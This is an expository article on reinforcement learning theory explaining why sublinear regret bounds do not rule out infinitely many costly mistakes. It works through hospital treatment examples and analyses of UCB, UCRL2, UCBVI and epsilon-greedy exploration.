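# Why sublinear regret does not rule out infinitely many costly mistakes in reinforcement learning

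## What do a regret bound and a mistake bound each promise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to act by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment it does not know beforehand, receives numerical rewards, and uses what it has seen to act better later. Practice and performance overlap. Kakade (2003) pointed out in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* that time the learner spends improving its behaviour often comes at the expense of using what it already knows. Errors made while learning therefore reduce the reward it collects, and much of the field's theory consists of proofs that a given algorithm will not make too many of them.

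A regret bound limits the total reward that the learner loses by not acting optimally from the start, while a mistake bound limits the number of times that it acts noticeably worse than it could. Most theoretical work has dealt with one or the other without asking how they relate. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) proved that a learner with small regret may still behave as badly as possible infinitely often. They had medicine in mind, where a system that chooses drugs could meet the best possible regret bound and still keep giving some patients the worst available treatment forever. They also proposed a stricter guarantee, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes of every size at once.

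### The episodic setting

Most of these results concern the episodic Markov decision process. An episode is one complete run of a task and lasts a fixed number of steps, H, called the horizon. At each step the learner observes which of S possible states the environment is in, picks one of A possible actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The environment then moves at random to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of these moves depend only on the current state, the action and the step number, not on the earlier history. After H steps the environment resets, and the next episode starts from a state drawn from the same distribution each time. The learner carries over only its knowledge from earlier episodes. It knows S, A and H, but not the probabilities.

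A policy is the rule, deterministic or randomised, by which the learner picks actions during an episode. Its value is the average total reward it earns per episode. The optimality gap of episode k, written Δ_k, is the highest value of any policy minus the value of the policy the learner used in that episode. The gap is always between 0 and H. It is used only for analysis, because the learner cannot compute it without knowing the probabilities it is trying to learn.

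The simplest nontrivial case, called a bandit, has one state and one step. For example, a hospital might have two treatments for the same illness, one that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 50%, without knowing these rates. Each patient is an episode, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Choosing the better treatment gives a gap of 0 and choosing the worse one gives a gap of 0.1, whether or not the patient recovers.

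### Regret, and three ways to bound it

Regret after T episodes is the sum of the gaps so far:

R(T) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T.

In the hospital example, regret is 0.1 times the number of patients who received the worse treatment. A regret of 10 after 10,000 patients means that 100 of them received it, and that the hospital should expect ten fewer recoveries than if it had known the recovery rates from the start.

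Regret never falls, because no gap is negative, and it never exceeds HT. If a learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to T. Theorists look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode, R(T)/T, tends to zero. If regret in the hospital were 0.1√T, the average loss would be 0.001 per patient after 10,000 patients and 0.0001 after a million.

R(T) is random because patients recover or not by chance, the learner reacts to what it sees, and it may also randomise its own choices. Two runs of one algorithm on the same problem can therefore have different regret. A theorem has to account for this randomness, and Dann and colleagues describe the usual ways of doing so.

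An *expected regret bound* limits the average of R(T) over all possible runs, so the regret in a single run can be much higher than the bound. Suppose a theorem limits expected regret to 20 after 10,000 patients, and giving every patient the worse treatment produces a regret of 1,000. A learner could do that in one run out of a hundred and still satisfy the bound, as long as the regret in the other runs averaged 10. A hospital that runs the algorithm once cannot know which kind of run it will get.

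A *high-probability regret bound* fixes a small failure probability δ, say 5%, and limits R(T) in all but that fraction of runs. In the remaining 5%, regret may be as large as HT. The bound also applies to only one T at a time. At most 5% of runs exceed the limit at patient 1,000 and at most 5% exceed it at patient 2,000, but these may be different runs, so over an unlimited future every run might exceed it at some point.

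A *uniform high-probability regret bound* closes that second loophole. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret stays below the limit at every T at once, so the runs that ever exceed it make up at most a fraction δ in total. The bound doesn't limit regret in those runs, which can be large enough to make the average over all runs large too.

*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to turn a high-probability regret bound into an expected one. The high-probability bound fails with probability at most δ, and regret in those runs can be as large as HT, so they add at most δHT to the average. Setting δ to about 1/T keeps this addition to about H, which does not grow with T, but the learner then has to know the number of episodes, T, beforehand.

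### How small regret can be

The best achievable regret is now almost fully known for finite episodic problems. For any algorithm, there is a problem with S states, A actions and horizon H on which expected regret is at least of the order of √(H³SAT), once T is large enough for this to lie below the trivial limit HT. Azar and colleagues' UCBVI algorithm (2017) came within logarithmic factors of this rate, but only after a start-up period of the order of S³AH³ episodes, which is five million for 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 10. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the start-up period with a high-probability bound that matches the lower bound for every T, up to logarithmic factors.

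Those factors can be large. In the same example, with a million episodes and δ at 5%, √(H³SAT) is about 224,000, well below the trivial limit of ten million. The logarithmic term in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues multiplies it by roughly 2,500, which makes the bound weaker than the trivial limit. In October 2026, Zamir and colleagues were the first to prove an expected regret bound of order √(H³SAT) with no logarithmic factor. Earlier algorithms encourage the learner to try actions it has rarely taken by adding an exploration bonus, an allowance for uncertainty, to each action's estimated value. This bonus typically contains a logarithm of T that never shrinks. In the new algorithm, the logarithm shrinks as observations accumulate. The result holds for sufficiently large T, bounds the average regret over runs, and assumes that the learner knows T.

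If the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode, one factor of H drops out under the root and the benchmark is √(H²SAT), up to logarithms. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) gives both rates and analyzes a much simpler method. Before each episode, the method draws a plausible model of the environment at random and then acts optimally for that model. The paper proves that this attains the √(H³SAT) rate, up to logarithms, when regret is also averaged over a prior distribution of problems.

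These are all worst-case rates, so they must hold for the hardest problem of a given size. In the hospital example, the rate is √(2T), ignoring constants. For the first 200 patients, this is at least as large as 0.1T, the regret of a hospital that always chose wrongly. On a fixed problem, regret can grow far more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of T. A separate literature studies these logarithmic bounds, which also increase with T.

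### Counting mistakes

An ε-mistake is an episode whose optimality gap exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. The mistake count N_ε is the number of such episodes over the learner's unlimited run. If the hospital sets ε at 0.05, every wrong treatment is a mistake, but at 0.2 none is, and N_ε is zero even for a learner that gives every patient the worse treatment.

A PAC mistake bound guarantees that, for one chosen ε, N_ε stays below a stated finite number with probability at least 1 − δ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. In the definition of Dann and colleagues, the stated number may grow polynomially in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). It does not depend on T, so it stays the same however many episodes the learner runs.

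The idea goes back to Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis, which considers a harder setting where the learner has no resets and follows one unbroken path through the environment. Kakade wanted to know how long the learner must explore before it can act near-optimally. He noted that this question is ill posed, because the learner cannot be expected to find the best plan for an entire run using only experience from that run. He therefore imposed a shorter planning horizon and asked, at each step, whether the learner's expected reward over that horizon, from its current state, was within ε of the best possible. He labelled the steps that met this test exploitation and the rest exploration. He called the number of exploration steps the "sample complexity of exploration" and, for a modified version of the R-max algorithm, proved a limit on it that does not depend on the length of the run.

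Strehl and Littman (2005) adopted this measure in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) then made it the basis of a general definition of efficient learning in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. Their intuition was that a fast learner acts poorly as few times as possible. They noted that the definition resembles the mistake bound Littlestone proposed in 1988 for programs that make a sequence of predictions, except that a mistake here is a poor policy rather than a wrong prediction. They also acknowledged that the definition does not restrict when the learner acts poorly, or how poorly it acts on those occasions.

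Early upper bounds on the number of mistakes were loose. Strehl and colleagues' bound for R-max grows as 1/ε³, so halving the tolerance ε allows eight times as many mistakes. Szita and Szepesvári (2010) and Auer (2011) gave bounds that grow only as 1/ε². In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) kept that rate and reduced the dependence on the planning horizon from the fourth power to the third, assuming that each action leads to at most two possible next states. They also proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Dann and colleagues extended the count to the episodic setting by counting episodes instead of steps. Kakade, and later Strehl and Littman, considered only deterministic learners. For a randomised learner, a mistake can be counted either by the policy chosen or by the action then taken. For example, a policy with a 10%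 chance of giving the worse treatment has a gap of 0.01, while a patient who receives that treatment loses 0.1.

### The other meaning of PAC

In the literature, "PAC" often refers to a different guarantee, in which the learner experiments for a stated number of episodes, stops, and outputs one policy. That policy must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner's behaviour during the experiment does not count. This meaning is closer to Valiant's original 1984 notion, from supervised learning, and Zhang and colleagues use it when they write that about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice.

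Suppose the hospital runs a clinical trial that splits patients evenly between its two treatments. By the usual normal approximation, a sample of about 270 patients will identify the better treatment roughly 95 times in 100. About 135 of those patients receive the worse treatment. The trial's guarantee concerns only its final recommendation, so it would be just as strong if nearly all of those errors fell on one ward. A PAC mistake bound also covers the patients treated during the trial and everyone treated afterwards.

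Strehl and Littman compared the two senses of PAC in 2005, but the two are still confused. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) defines PAC by the policy the learner outputs, and credits Strehl, Li and Littman with bringing the framework to sequential decisions. But Strehl, Li and Littman's definition counts bad time steps, and they explicitly contrast it with the "off-line" kind.

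### One sequence of gaps, two summaries

Regret and the mistake count are both computed from the gaps Δ_1, Δ_2, Δ_3 and so on, one for each episode. Regret after T episodes is the sum of the first T gaps. The mistake count N_ε is the number of gaps larger than ε over all episodes, not just the first T.

A few large errors can add up to the same regret as many small ones. Suppose the hospital also has a third treatment, which cures 59% of patients. A learner that gives 100 patients the treatment that cures 50%, and makes no other errors, has the same regret as one that never uses that treatment but gives 1,000 patients the one that cures 59%.

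| | Regret | N_ε for ε = 0.05 | N_ε for ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gaps of 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 gaps of 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Two algorithms can have the same regret, and which one has made more mistakes then depends only on how large a loss counts as a mistake. Dann and colleagues make the same point with a medical example, noting that a regret bound does not distinguish severe complications from minor side effects, as a doctor would want to.

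This difference disappears when there are only the original two treatments. Every bar then has height 0 or 0.1, so for any ε below 0.1 the regret so far is a tenth of the number of mistakes so far. The two guarantees still differ in how many mistakes they allow as time passes. Suppose one learner has a regret bound of √T and another has a mistake bound of 1,000. Each may give the worse treatment to 1,000 of the first 10,000 patients. The regret bound allows 10,000 wrong treatments among the first million patients and 100,000 among the first hundred million, while the mistake bound still allows 1,000.

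## How can regret grow slower than time while mistakes never stop?

Every ε-mistake adds more than ε to the regret, and no episode ever subtracts from it. If a learner makes N ε-mistakes in its first T episodes, its regret is therefore at least εN, which gives

N ≤ R(T)/ε.

For the hospital with the 60% and 50% treatments, a regret bound of √T allows the worse treatment for 10% of the first 10,000 patients but only 1% of the first million. The allowed share keeps falling towards zero while the allowed number keeps rising. Mistakes become rare under any sublinear regret bound, but the bound limits their total number only if it stays below a fixed value as T grows.

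Two simple schedules show that a learner whose average loss vanishes can keep making mistakes forever. The inequality alone does not prove this, because it gives only an upper limit.

### Mistakes at the squares and at the powers of two

Suppose the hospital gives the worse treatment to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the perfect squares, and the better treatment to everyone else. Of the first million patients, 1,000 get the worse treatment. Each of these mistakes adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of 100, compared with 100,000 if every choice had been wrong. The average regret has fallen to 0.0001 per patient, but the next mistake comes at patient 1,002,001, and the mistakes never stop because there are infinitely many perfect squares.

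A second hospital also never stops making mistakes, but it makes them only on patients whose numbers are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). It makes 20 mistakes in the first million patients, for a regret of 2.

| Patients so far | Mistakes at the squares | Regret | Mistakes at the powers of two | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
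| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 40 | 4 |

Patient 524,288 in the second hospital gets the same inferior treatment as patient 1, even though the hospital by then has the records of more than half a million people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that patients in a clinical trial should get better treatments as the data accumulate, but sublinear regret guarantees this only on average.

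Steier calls regret an average-case metric, suited to settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable and the learner will operate for a long time. Operating for longer reduces each mistake's effect on the average, but it also gives the learner time to make more mistakes.

### Any growing bound leaves room

Regret grows like √T in the first hospital and like log T in the second. A bound that grows even more slowly would force the mistakes further apart, but Dann and colleagues proved that it can still allow infinitely many. For any uniform high-probability regret bound F(T) that tends to infinity as T grows, there is a problem and a learner that satisfies the bound on that problem but makes infinitely many mistakes at every sufficiently small tolerance.

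The proof is a few lines long and starts with a problem in which at least one policy is worse than the best by a gap ε. It then uses a function L(T) that starts at L(0) = 0, never decreases, never exceeds F(T) and tends to infinity. If F never decreases, L can equal F from the first episode on. Otherwise, L(T) can be the lowest value that F takes from T onwards.

The learner plays the worse policy in episode k if the integer part of L(k)/ε differs from the integer part of L(k−1)/ε, and the best policy otherwise. L acts like an allowance for regret that grows over time. Whenever it reaches another multiple of ε, the learner makes a mistake that adds ε to its regret.

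This learner keeps the bound. The integer part of L(k)/ε starts at zero, never falls, and rises by at least one at every mistake, so the number of mistakes in T episodes is at most L(T)/ε. Each mistake costs exactly ε. Hence

R(T) ≤ ε · L(T)/ε = L(T) ≤ F(T).

The algorithm also never stops making mistakes. If it did, the integer part of L(k)/ε would stay the same from some episode on, so L would be bounded. But L tends to infinity. Each mistake has a gap of exactly ε, so it counts as a mistake at any tolerance below ε, such as the ε/2 that Dann and colleagues use.

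The first hospital follows this recipe with ε = 0.1 and L(T) = 0.1√T, because the integer part of √k changes exactly when k is a perfect square. If L(T) is √T instead, the limit grows so fast at first that the first 25 patients all get the worse treatment. Mistakes then become less frequent, reaching 9,975 by the millionth patient, for a regret of 997.5 against a limit of 1,000. If L(T) is 0.1 log₂(log₂ T), which grows far more slowly, the first five mistakes fall on patients 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296.

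The learner fixes its schedule in advance, so its regret is the same in every run. It therefore satisfies the bound with certainty at every T simultaneously, and also in expectation. So on this problem, none of the three kinds of regret bound (expected, high-probability or uniform) rules out infinitely many mistakes.

### How bad the mistakes can be

The proof works for any policy that is worse than the best, including the worst one. Suppose the hospital also stocks a treatment that cures nobody, with a gap of 0.6, and has to keep its regret within 0.1√T. The allowance must now grow by 0.6 before each mistake, so the hospital can give the useless treatment to patients 36, 144, 324 and so on, the squares of the multiples of six. By the millionth patient, 166 people have received it, and the regret is 99.6. Giving 1,000 people the treatment that cures half of them leads to almost the same regret,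 100.

A regret bound therefore allows fewer severe mistakes than mild ones, in proportion to their severity. It still allows infinitely many severe mistakes, because no gap can exceed H and the bound eventually exceeds every multiple of H.

In the drug-treatment example of Dann and colleagues, regret adds rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects together. It helps to design the reward so that a complication lowers it far more than a side effect does, but this only sets how many side effects count as much as one complication. If a complication adds 0.5 to the regret and a side effect adds 0.005, one complication counts as much as a hundred side effects. However large that ratio is, a regret bound that grows without limit will eventually allow another complication.

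The gap is also an average over everything that can happen under a policy. If recovery scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a drug that kills one patient in a thousand and otherwise works as well as the best drug has a gap of at most 0.001. Severe complications produce a large gap only if they are common or heavily weighted in the reward.

### Where the border lies

Regret is called constant if it never exceeds a fixed number C, however long the learner runs. The counting inequality then gives N_ε ≤ C/ε over an unlimited run, for every ε. If a hospital has two treatments and its regret never exceeds 2, it gives the worse one to at most 20 patients in total.

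Constant regret implies finitely many ε-mistakes for every ε, while any bound that tends to infinity permits infinitely many. Every regret bound falls into one of these two cases. If a bound does not tend to infinity, it keeps returning to or below some fixed number, and since regret never decreases, the regret can never exceed that number.

The border explains why some researchers want constant regret. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* that people commonly expect a learner to master its task after a bounded number of mistakes. They say that regret bounds that grow with the logarithm of the number of episodes contradict this expectation. "Contradict" is a little strong, since a learner may do better than its upper bound requires. A growing bound just doesn't support the expectation.

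The border applies to what a regret bound can guarantee, since a particular learner can have unbounded regret and still make only finitely many ε-mistakes for every ε. Suppose the hospital gives patient k the worse treatment with probability 1/k, drawing independently each time. The gap of this randomised policy is 0.1/k, which exceeds 0.05 only for the first patient and 0.001 only for the first 99. Regret grows like 0.1 times the natural logarithm of T and is about 1.44 after a million patients. In the powers-of-two hospital, regret is 2 at that point and also grows logarithmically, but the hospital makes infinitely many mistakes. The growth rate of regret is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

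Even in the hospital that randomises, infinitely many patients get the worse treatment, because the probabilities 1/k add up to infinity. On average, about 14 of the first million patients get it. The policy counts as nearly optimal for each late patient because the chance of the worse treatment is small, but that small chance doesn't reduce the harm to a patient who draws it.

In some problems, every suboptimal policy has a gap of at least some fixed size. Each suboptimal episode then adds at least that much to the regret, and at most H, so regret is bounded exactly when the number of suboptimal episodes is finite. *Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* (Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2021) uses this link in a proof. It assumes a single best action in each state and a positive smallest gap, and concludes that a learner with constant regret can choose suboptimal actions only finitely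 many times.

If gaps can be arbitrarily small, an algorithm can have constant regret and still lose something in every episode. For example, gaps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, halving each episode, add up to no more than 0.2. Only finitely many of them exceed any given ε > 0, but none is zero.

This matters when researchers count every imperfect choice as a mistake, as Kitaoka (2026) does in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*. The learner in that paper watches an agent make decisions and tries to infer the weights behind them. It makes a mistake whenever its own proposal differs from the agent's choice. Kitaoka compares methods, including one whose regret bound does not depend on T but which comes with no finite bound on the number of mistakes.

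Kitaoka obtains both limits by assuming that, under some set of weights, the correct choice beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin γ. The learner changes its estimate only after a mistake, so the limit on its accumulated loss grows with the number of mistakes N instead of the number of rounds T. If this loss is at most c√N for some constant c, and each mistake adds at least γ, then γN ≤ c√N, so N ≤ (c/γ)². A limit of c√T does not cap the number of mistakes in this way, because it keeps growing even during rounds without mistakes. Kitaoka's learner does have an advantage over the hospital, because it sees the correct choice after every round, whereas the hospital sees only how a patient fared on the treatment given.

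### An average that tends to zero

Sublinear regret means that the average gap, R(T)/T, tends to zero. By the definition of a limit, a learner makes finitely many ε-mistakes for every ε > 0 exactly when the gaps themselves tend to zero. If a sequence tends to zero, so does its average, as Cauchy proved in 1821. The converse is false. In the squares hospital, the gaps keep returning to 0.1 even though their average tends to zero.

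It is possible to state exactly what a vanishing average does guarantee. Divide the first T episodes into the N that are ε-mistakes and the rest. The mistakes cost at most H each and the others at most ε each, so

R(T)/T ≤ H · N/T + ε.

If the share of mistakes, N/T, tends to zero for every ε, then so does the average loss. The converse follows from the counting inequality, since N/T is at most R(T)/(εT). Sublinear regret is therefore equivalent to the share of mistakes tending to zero at every tolerance ε. The mistakes then form a set of density zero, which can still be infinite, as the sets of squares, powers of two and primes are.

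Lattimore and Hutter drew the same distinction six years before the theorem of Dann and colleagues, for learners that get no resets. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), they call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the best possible value, and weakly so if only the average does. They note that a weakly optimal policy can still make infinitely many bad mistakes, in a fraction of the time that tends to zero. They chose the average to allow this, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They write that one could instead require the number of serious errors over n steps to grow more slowly than log n. The errors would then be much further apart, but there could still be infinitely many.

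Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reports that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across a broad class of computable environments, which is a reason to settle for less than full convergence. It also describes an intermediate requirement, that the probability of being ε-suboptimal at a given time should tend to zero. This requirement also allows endless mistakes. In the hospital that randomises, patient k gets the worse treatment with probability 1/k, which tends to zero, yet the hospital keeps giving wrong treatments forever.

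### A learner that errs on purpose

The proof by Dann and colleagues uses a learner that nobody would build in practice, because it starts with the best policy and departs from it on a schedule. Its regret bound also holds only on the problem it was designed for. If the cure rates of the two treatments were swapped, the learner would choose the wrong treatment for almost every patient. The theorem shows that a growing regret bound doesn't imply that mistakes end, but it isn't evidence that any learner in use behaves this way.

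The advance knowledge is not essential, however. Suppose a learner keeps its regret below c√T on every problem with two treatments. We can set aside the patients at the perfect squares, give them the two treatments alternately, and run the learner on everyone else as if those patients did not exist. The patients set aside add at most √T to the regret, because no gap exceeds 1, so the total stays below (c + 1)√T on every problem, which is the same rate as before. But if one treatment is worse, half of the patients set aside get it. That makes 500 mistakes in the first million patients, and the mistakes never stop. A hospital might do this to check that an old finding still holds, for example.

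Avoiding bad episodes can also increase a learner's regret. *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* (2025) studies a learner that repeatedly faces a sequence of offers and must decide when to accept one. The paper examines whether the learner can match a baseline method in every round and also have low regret. If the learner sees the offers only up to the point where it stops, matching the baseline forces its regret to grow at least as fast as T/log T, far above the usual √T. If it sees all the offers afterwards, matching the baseline with certainty in every round forces its regret to grow in proportion to T, but low regret is possible if it only has to match the baseline with high probability.

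That result concerns how well the learner does in each round against a baseline, and it does not settle whether serious mistakes must recur forever. For a learner such as UCBVI, this depends on how its exploration bonus changes over time, which can differ between learners with the same regret bound.

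## Do standard learning algorithms really keep making mistakes?

The learner in the proof by Dann and colleagues is designed to make mistakes, but some of the best-known algorithms with proven regret bounds also take bad actions infinitely often, even though they are designed to find the best one. This happens because their exploration bonus contains a logarithm that grows for as long as the learner runs.

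### Optimism and UCB

These algorithms follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner values each action as highly as its data plausibly allow, then picks the action with the highest value. An action with few trials might be better than it looks, so its estimated value gets a large bonus. If the action performs poorly, its value falls and the learner tries another. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) write in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that almost all reinforcement-learning algorithms with polynomial bounds on sample complexity explore this way.

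The standard example for bandits is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed. The learner tries each action once. After that, in episode t, it picks the action with the highest value of

observed average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that action so far. The second term is the exploration bonus. It shrinks when the learner tries the action, because n rises, and grows when the learner leaves the action alone, because t rises.

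UCB's expected regret grows only logarithmically. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of slides by Cesa-Bianchi, gives an upper bound of (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K after T rounds, for K actions whose smallest nonzero gap is Δ. In the hospital with the 60% and 50% treatments, the bound is about 2,220 after a million patients, which allows about 22,000 wrong choices on average.

### What happens to a treatment left untried

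Suppose the hospital has used UCB for a million patients and has given 2,763 of them the worse treatment. If half of those recovered, the observed average is 0.5 and the bonus is √(2 × 13.8 / 2,763), or about 0.1. The total is 0.6, equal to the cure rate of the better treatment. Giving one more patient the worse treatment pushes the total slightly below 0.6, and the hospital goes back to the better one. n then stays at 2,764 while ln t keeps rising. About 5,000 patients later, the bonus is back at 0.1 and another patient gets the worse treatment.

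The hospital makes a wrong choice each time the bonus makes up for the gap of 0.1. Setting √(2 ln t / n) equal to 0.1 gives

n ≈ 2 ln t / 0.1² = 200 ln t.

| Patients so far | Wrong choices | Regret | Patients until the next wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 276 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4,140 | 414 | 5 million |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 5,530 | 553 | 5 billion |

Between one wrong choice and the next, ln t grows by 1/200, so t grows by about 0.5%. Every tenfold increase in the number of patients therefore adds about 460 wrong choices, whether the increase is from one million to ten million or from one billion to ten billion. For a real hospital, the first few thousand wrong choices matter far more than the infinitely many that follow.

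For the treatment that cures nobody, the gap is 0.6, so the same calculation gives an n of about 2 ln t / 0.6², or 77 patients in the first million, 115 in the first billion and 154 in the first trillion. The algorithm returns less often to a treatment with a larger gap, but it never stops returning to it.

The approximation leaves out noise in the observed cure rates and the better treatment's own bonus. After a million patients, that bonus is about 0.005, and including it lowers the number of wrong choices from 2,760 to about 2,490. The bonus matters much more at the start. For the first 1,000 patients, the approximation gives 1,380 wrong choices, which is impossible, while a calculation with both treatments' bonuses gives about 250.

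UCB never stops returning to the worse treatment, and showing this doesn't require the approximation. Suppose UCB gave the worse treatment only finitely often. That treatment's n would stop growing, and its bonus would grow without limit because ln t does. Every later patient would get the better treatment, so that treatment's bonus would shrink towards zero, and its observed cure rate can't exceed 1. Eventually the worse treatment would have the higher total and UCB would have to choose it again, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds for every run, whatever the patients' outcomes. Each time UCB returns to the worse treatment, it chooses it with probability 1, so the optimality gap for that patient is the full 0.1.

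### Why designers let the bonus grow

A learner without any bonus can permanently stop choosing the best action because of bad luck. Suppose the hospital tries each treatment on one patient and from then on always picks the one with the higher observed cure rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, the better treatment fails on its first patient and the worse one succeeds. The hospital then never tries the better treatment again, because its average stays at 0 while the worse one's average always remains above 0. In these runs regret grows by 0.1 per patient forever, so expected regret is at least 0.02T.

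A bonus of √(c/n) with a fixed c makes this outcome rarer but doesn't rule it out, since a long enough string of failures can still leave the best treatment valued below the second best. Once the learner stops trying the best treatment, that treatment's average and bonus stop changing, so it remains valued below the second best.

With a growing bonus, the learner always returns to the best treatment eventually. A bad treatment can look the same as a good one with unlucky results, so the bonus has to bring the learner back to both. Dann and colleagues proved that sublinear expected regret requires some of this retrying to continue forever.

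The logarithm comes from the confidence level the designers wanted. Cesa-Bianchi explains UCB's bonus as the width of a confidence interval that contains the action's true average with probability 1 − 1/t. The permitted chance of error is one in a thousand at patient 1,000 and one in a million at patient 1,000,000. The interval's width depends on the logarithm of this chance, so a much smaller chance of error requires only a moderately wider interval. Reducing it from 1/t to 1/t⁶ multiplies the logarithm by six and the width by less than 2.5.

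### The same logarithm in UCRL2 and UCBVI

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, applied optimism to environments with many states and no resets. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a set of all models of the environment that are plausible given its data. It finds the model and policy with the highest average reward and follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. For an action that it has tried n times in a given state, a plausible average reward lies within

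√(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one, where t is the step at which the learner last chose a policy. A similar formula, also with t inside a logarithm, limits how far the transition probabilities may lie from the observed frequencies.

If UCRL2 neglects an action, n stays fixed and both ranges widen, just as UCB's bonus does. Eventually the plausible models include one in which the action earns the maximum reward at every step, however badly it did before. The logarithm again widens the ranges so that confidence can grow over time. At step t, the true environment lies outside the plausible set with probability at most δ/(15t⁶), and these probabilities add up to less than δ over an unlimited run.

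Jaksch and colleagues also count mistakes. They look at each stretch of steps under one policy and call it bad if the average loss per step exceeds ε. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the number of steps in bad stretches up to step T is at most

1,156 · D²S²A · log(T/δ) / ε².

Here D is the diameter of the environment, the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. The formula resembles a PAC mistake bound, but the limit keeps growing with T. It is only an upper limit, so on its own it doesn't show that the mistakes continue.

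UCBVI, the algorithm of Azar and colleagues for episodic problems, adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action in each state. In its simpler version the bonus is

7H · ln(5SAT/δ) / √n,

where T is the total number of steps, not of episodes. Dann and colleagues name UCRL2 and UCBVI as algorithms that fail their Uniform-PAC standard, and they blame this logarithm, because it causes the learner to try each action in each state infinitely often.

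The explanation of Dann and colleagues does not apply directly to UCBVI as published. Azar and colleagues fix T in advance, so the logarithm is constant throughout the run and the regret bound doesn't cover steps after T. Their algorithm also replaces an action's optimistic value only if the new value is lower, so the value of a neglected action can't rise. The explanation does fit a version that drops this rule and lets the logarithm grow with the number of episodes played. It also fits a version that restarts with a larger T whenever the old T runs out, because the learner then has to relearn which actions are bad.

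The growing logarithm can slow learning long before it matters whether mistakes continue forever. Dann and colleagues compared UCBVI with their own algorithm on randomly generated problems with 5, 50 or 200 states, 3 actions and a horizon of 10. Their algorithm's bonus doesn't grow while an action goes untried. The two algorithms differed essentially only in how fast their confidence ranges shrink, and UCBVI learned markedly more slowly.

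### Random exploration at a shrinking rate

Many learners in use are not optimistic. The survey *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that modern deep reinforcement learning, which represents values or policies with neural networks, relies on various heuristics to encourage exploration. In continuous control, for example, designers often add random noise to the actions. Whether such a learner keeps making mistakes depends on how its designers reduce the randomness over time.

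The simplest method of this kind is ε-greedy exploration. (Here ε is a probability, unrelated to the tolerance in "ε-mistake".) In episode t the learner picks an action at random with probability ε_t, and otherwise picks the action with the best observed average. If ε_t stays at 1%, the random picks give half a percent of the hospital's patients the worse treatment forever, and regret grows in proportion to T. Regret is sublinear only if ε_t shrinks towards zero.

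A natural choice is ε_t = 1/t. The expected number of random choices in the first T episodes is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which grows without bound because each doubling of T adds at least 1/2. For example, going from T = 4 to T = 8 adds four terms of at least 1/8 each. Because the sum diverges and the learner draws independently in each episode, it makes infinitely many random choices with probability 1. On average, about 14 of the first million patients get a random treatment, and about 7 of those get the worse one. These random mistakes occur at half the rate of those at the hospital that erred with probability 1/k.

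Fourteen random choices are far too few to tell a 60% cure rate from a 50% one, so the observed averages can favour the wrong treatment for a long time. If the algorithm chose at random with probability 23/t, capped at 1, it would make about 270 random choices in the first million patients, and 53 more each time the number of patients grew tenfold. A clinical trial needs roughly 270 patients to identify the better treatment 95% of the time.

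With a rate of 1/t², the sum converges, so the hospital can expect fewer than two random choices in total, and the random mistakes eventually stop. But if the better treatment did badly in its first few trials, the hospital may never find out that it is better, which is the same problem a learner with no bonus has.

### Returns that last longer and longer

Recent papers treat it as known that optimistic methods return to bad actions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who repeatedly play a game with unknown payoffs. The goal is good play in every round, so the paper rules out UCB-style methods, which occasionally pick bad actions to explore. It relies on a proof by Liu and colleagues that a log t term in the bonus forces UCB to play suboptimal actions infinitely often. Liu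 and colleagues expect optimistic methods to have lower regret at first than methods that permanently discard bad actions, but higher regret once those methods have finished discarding.

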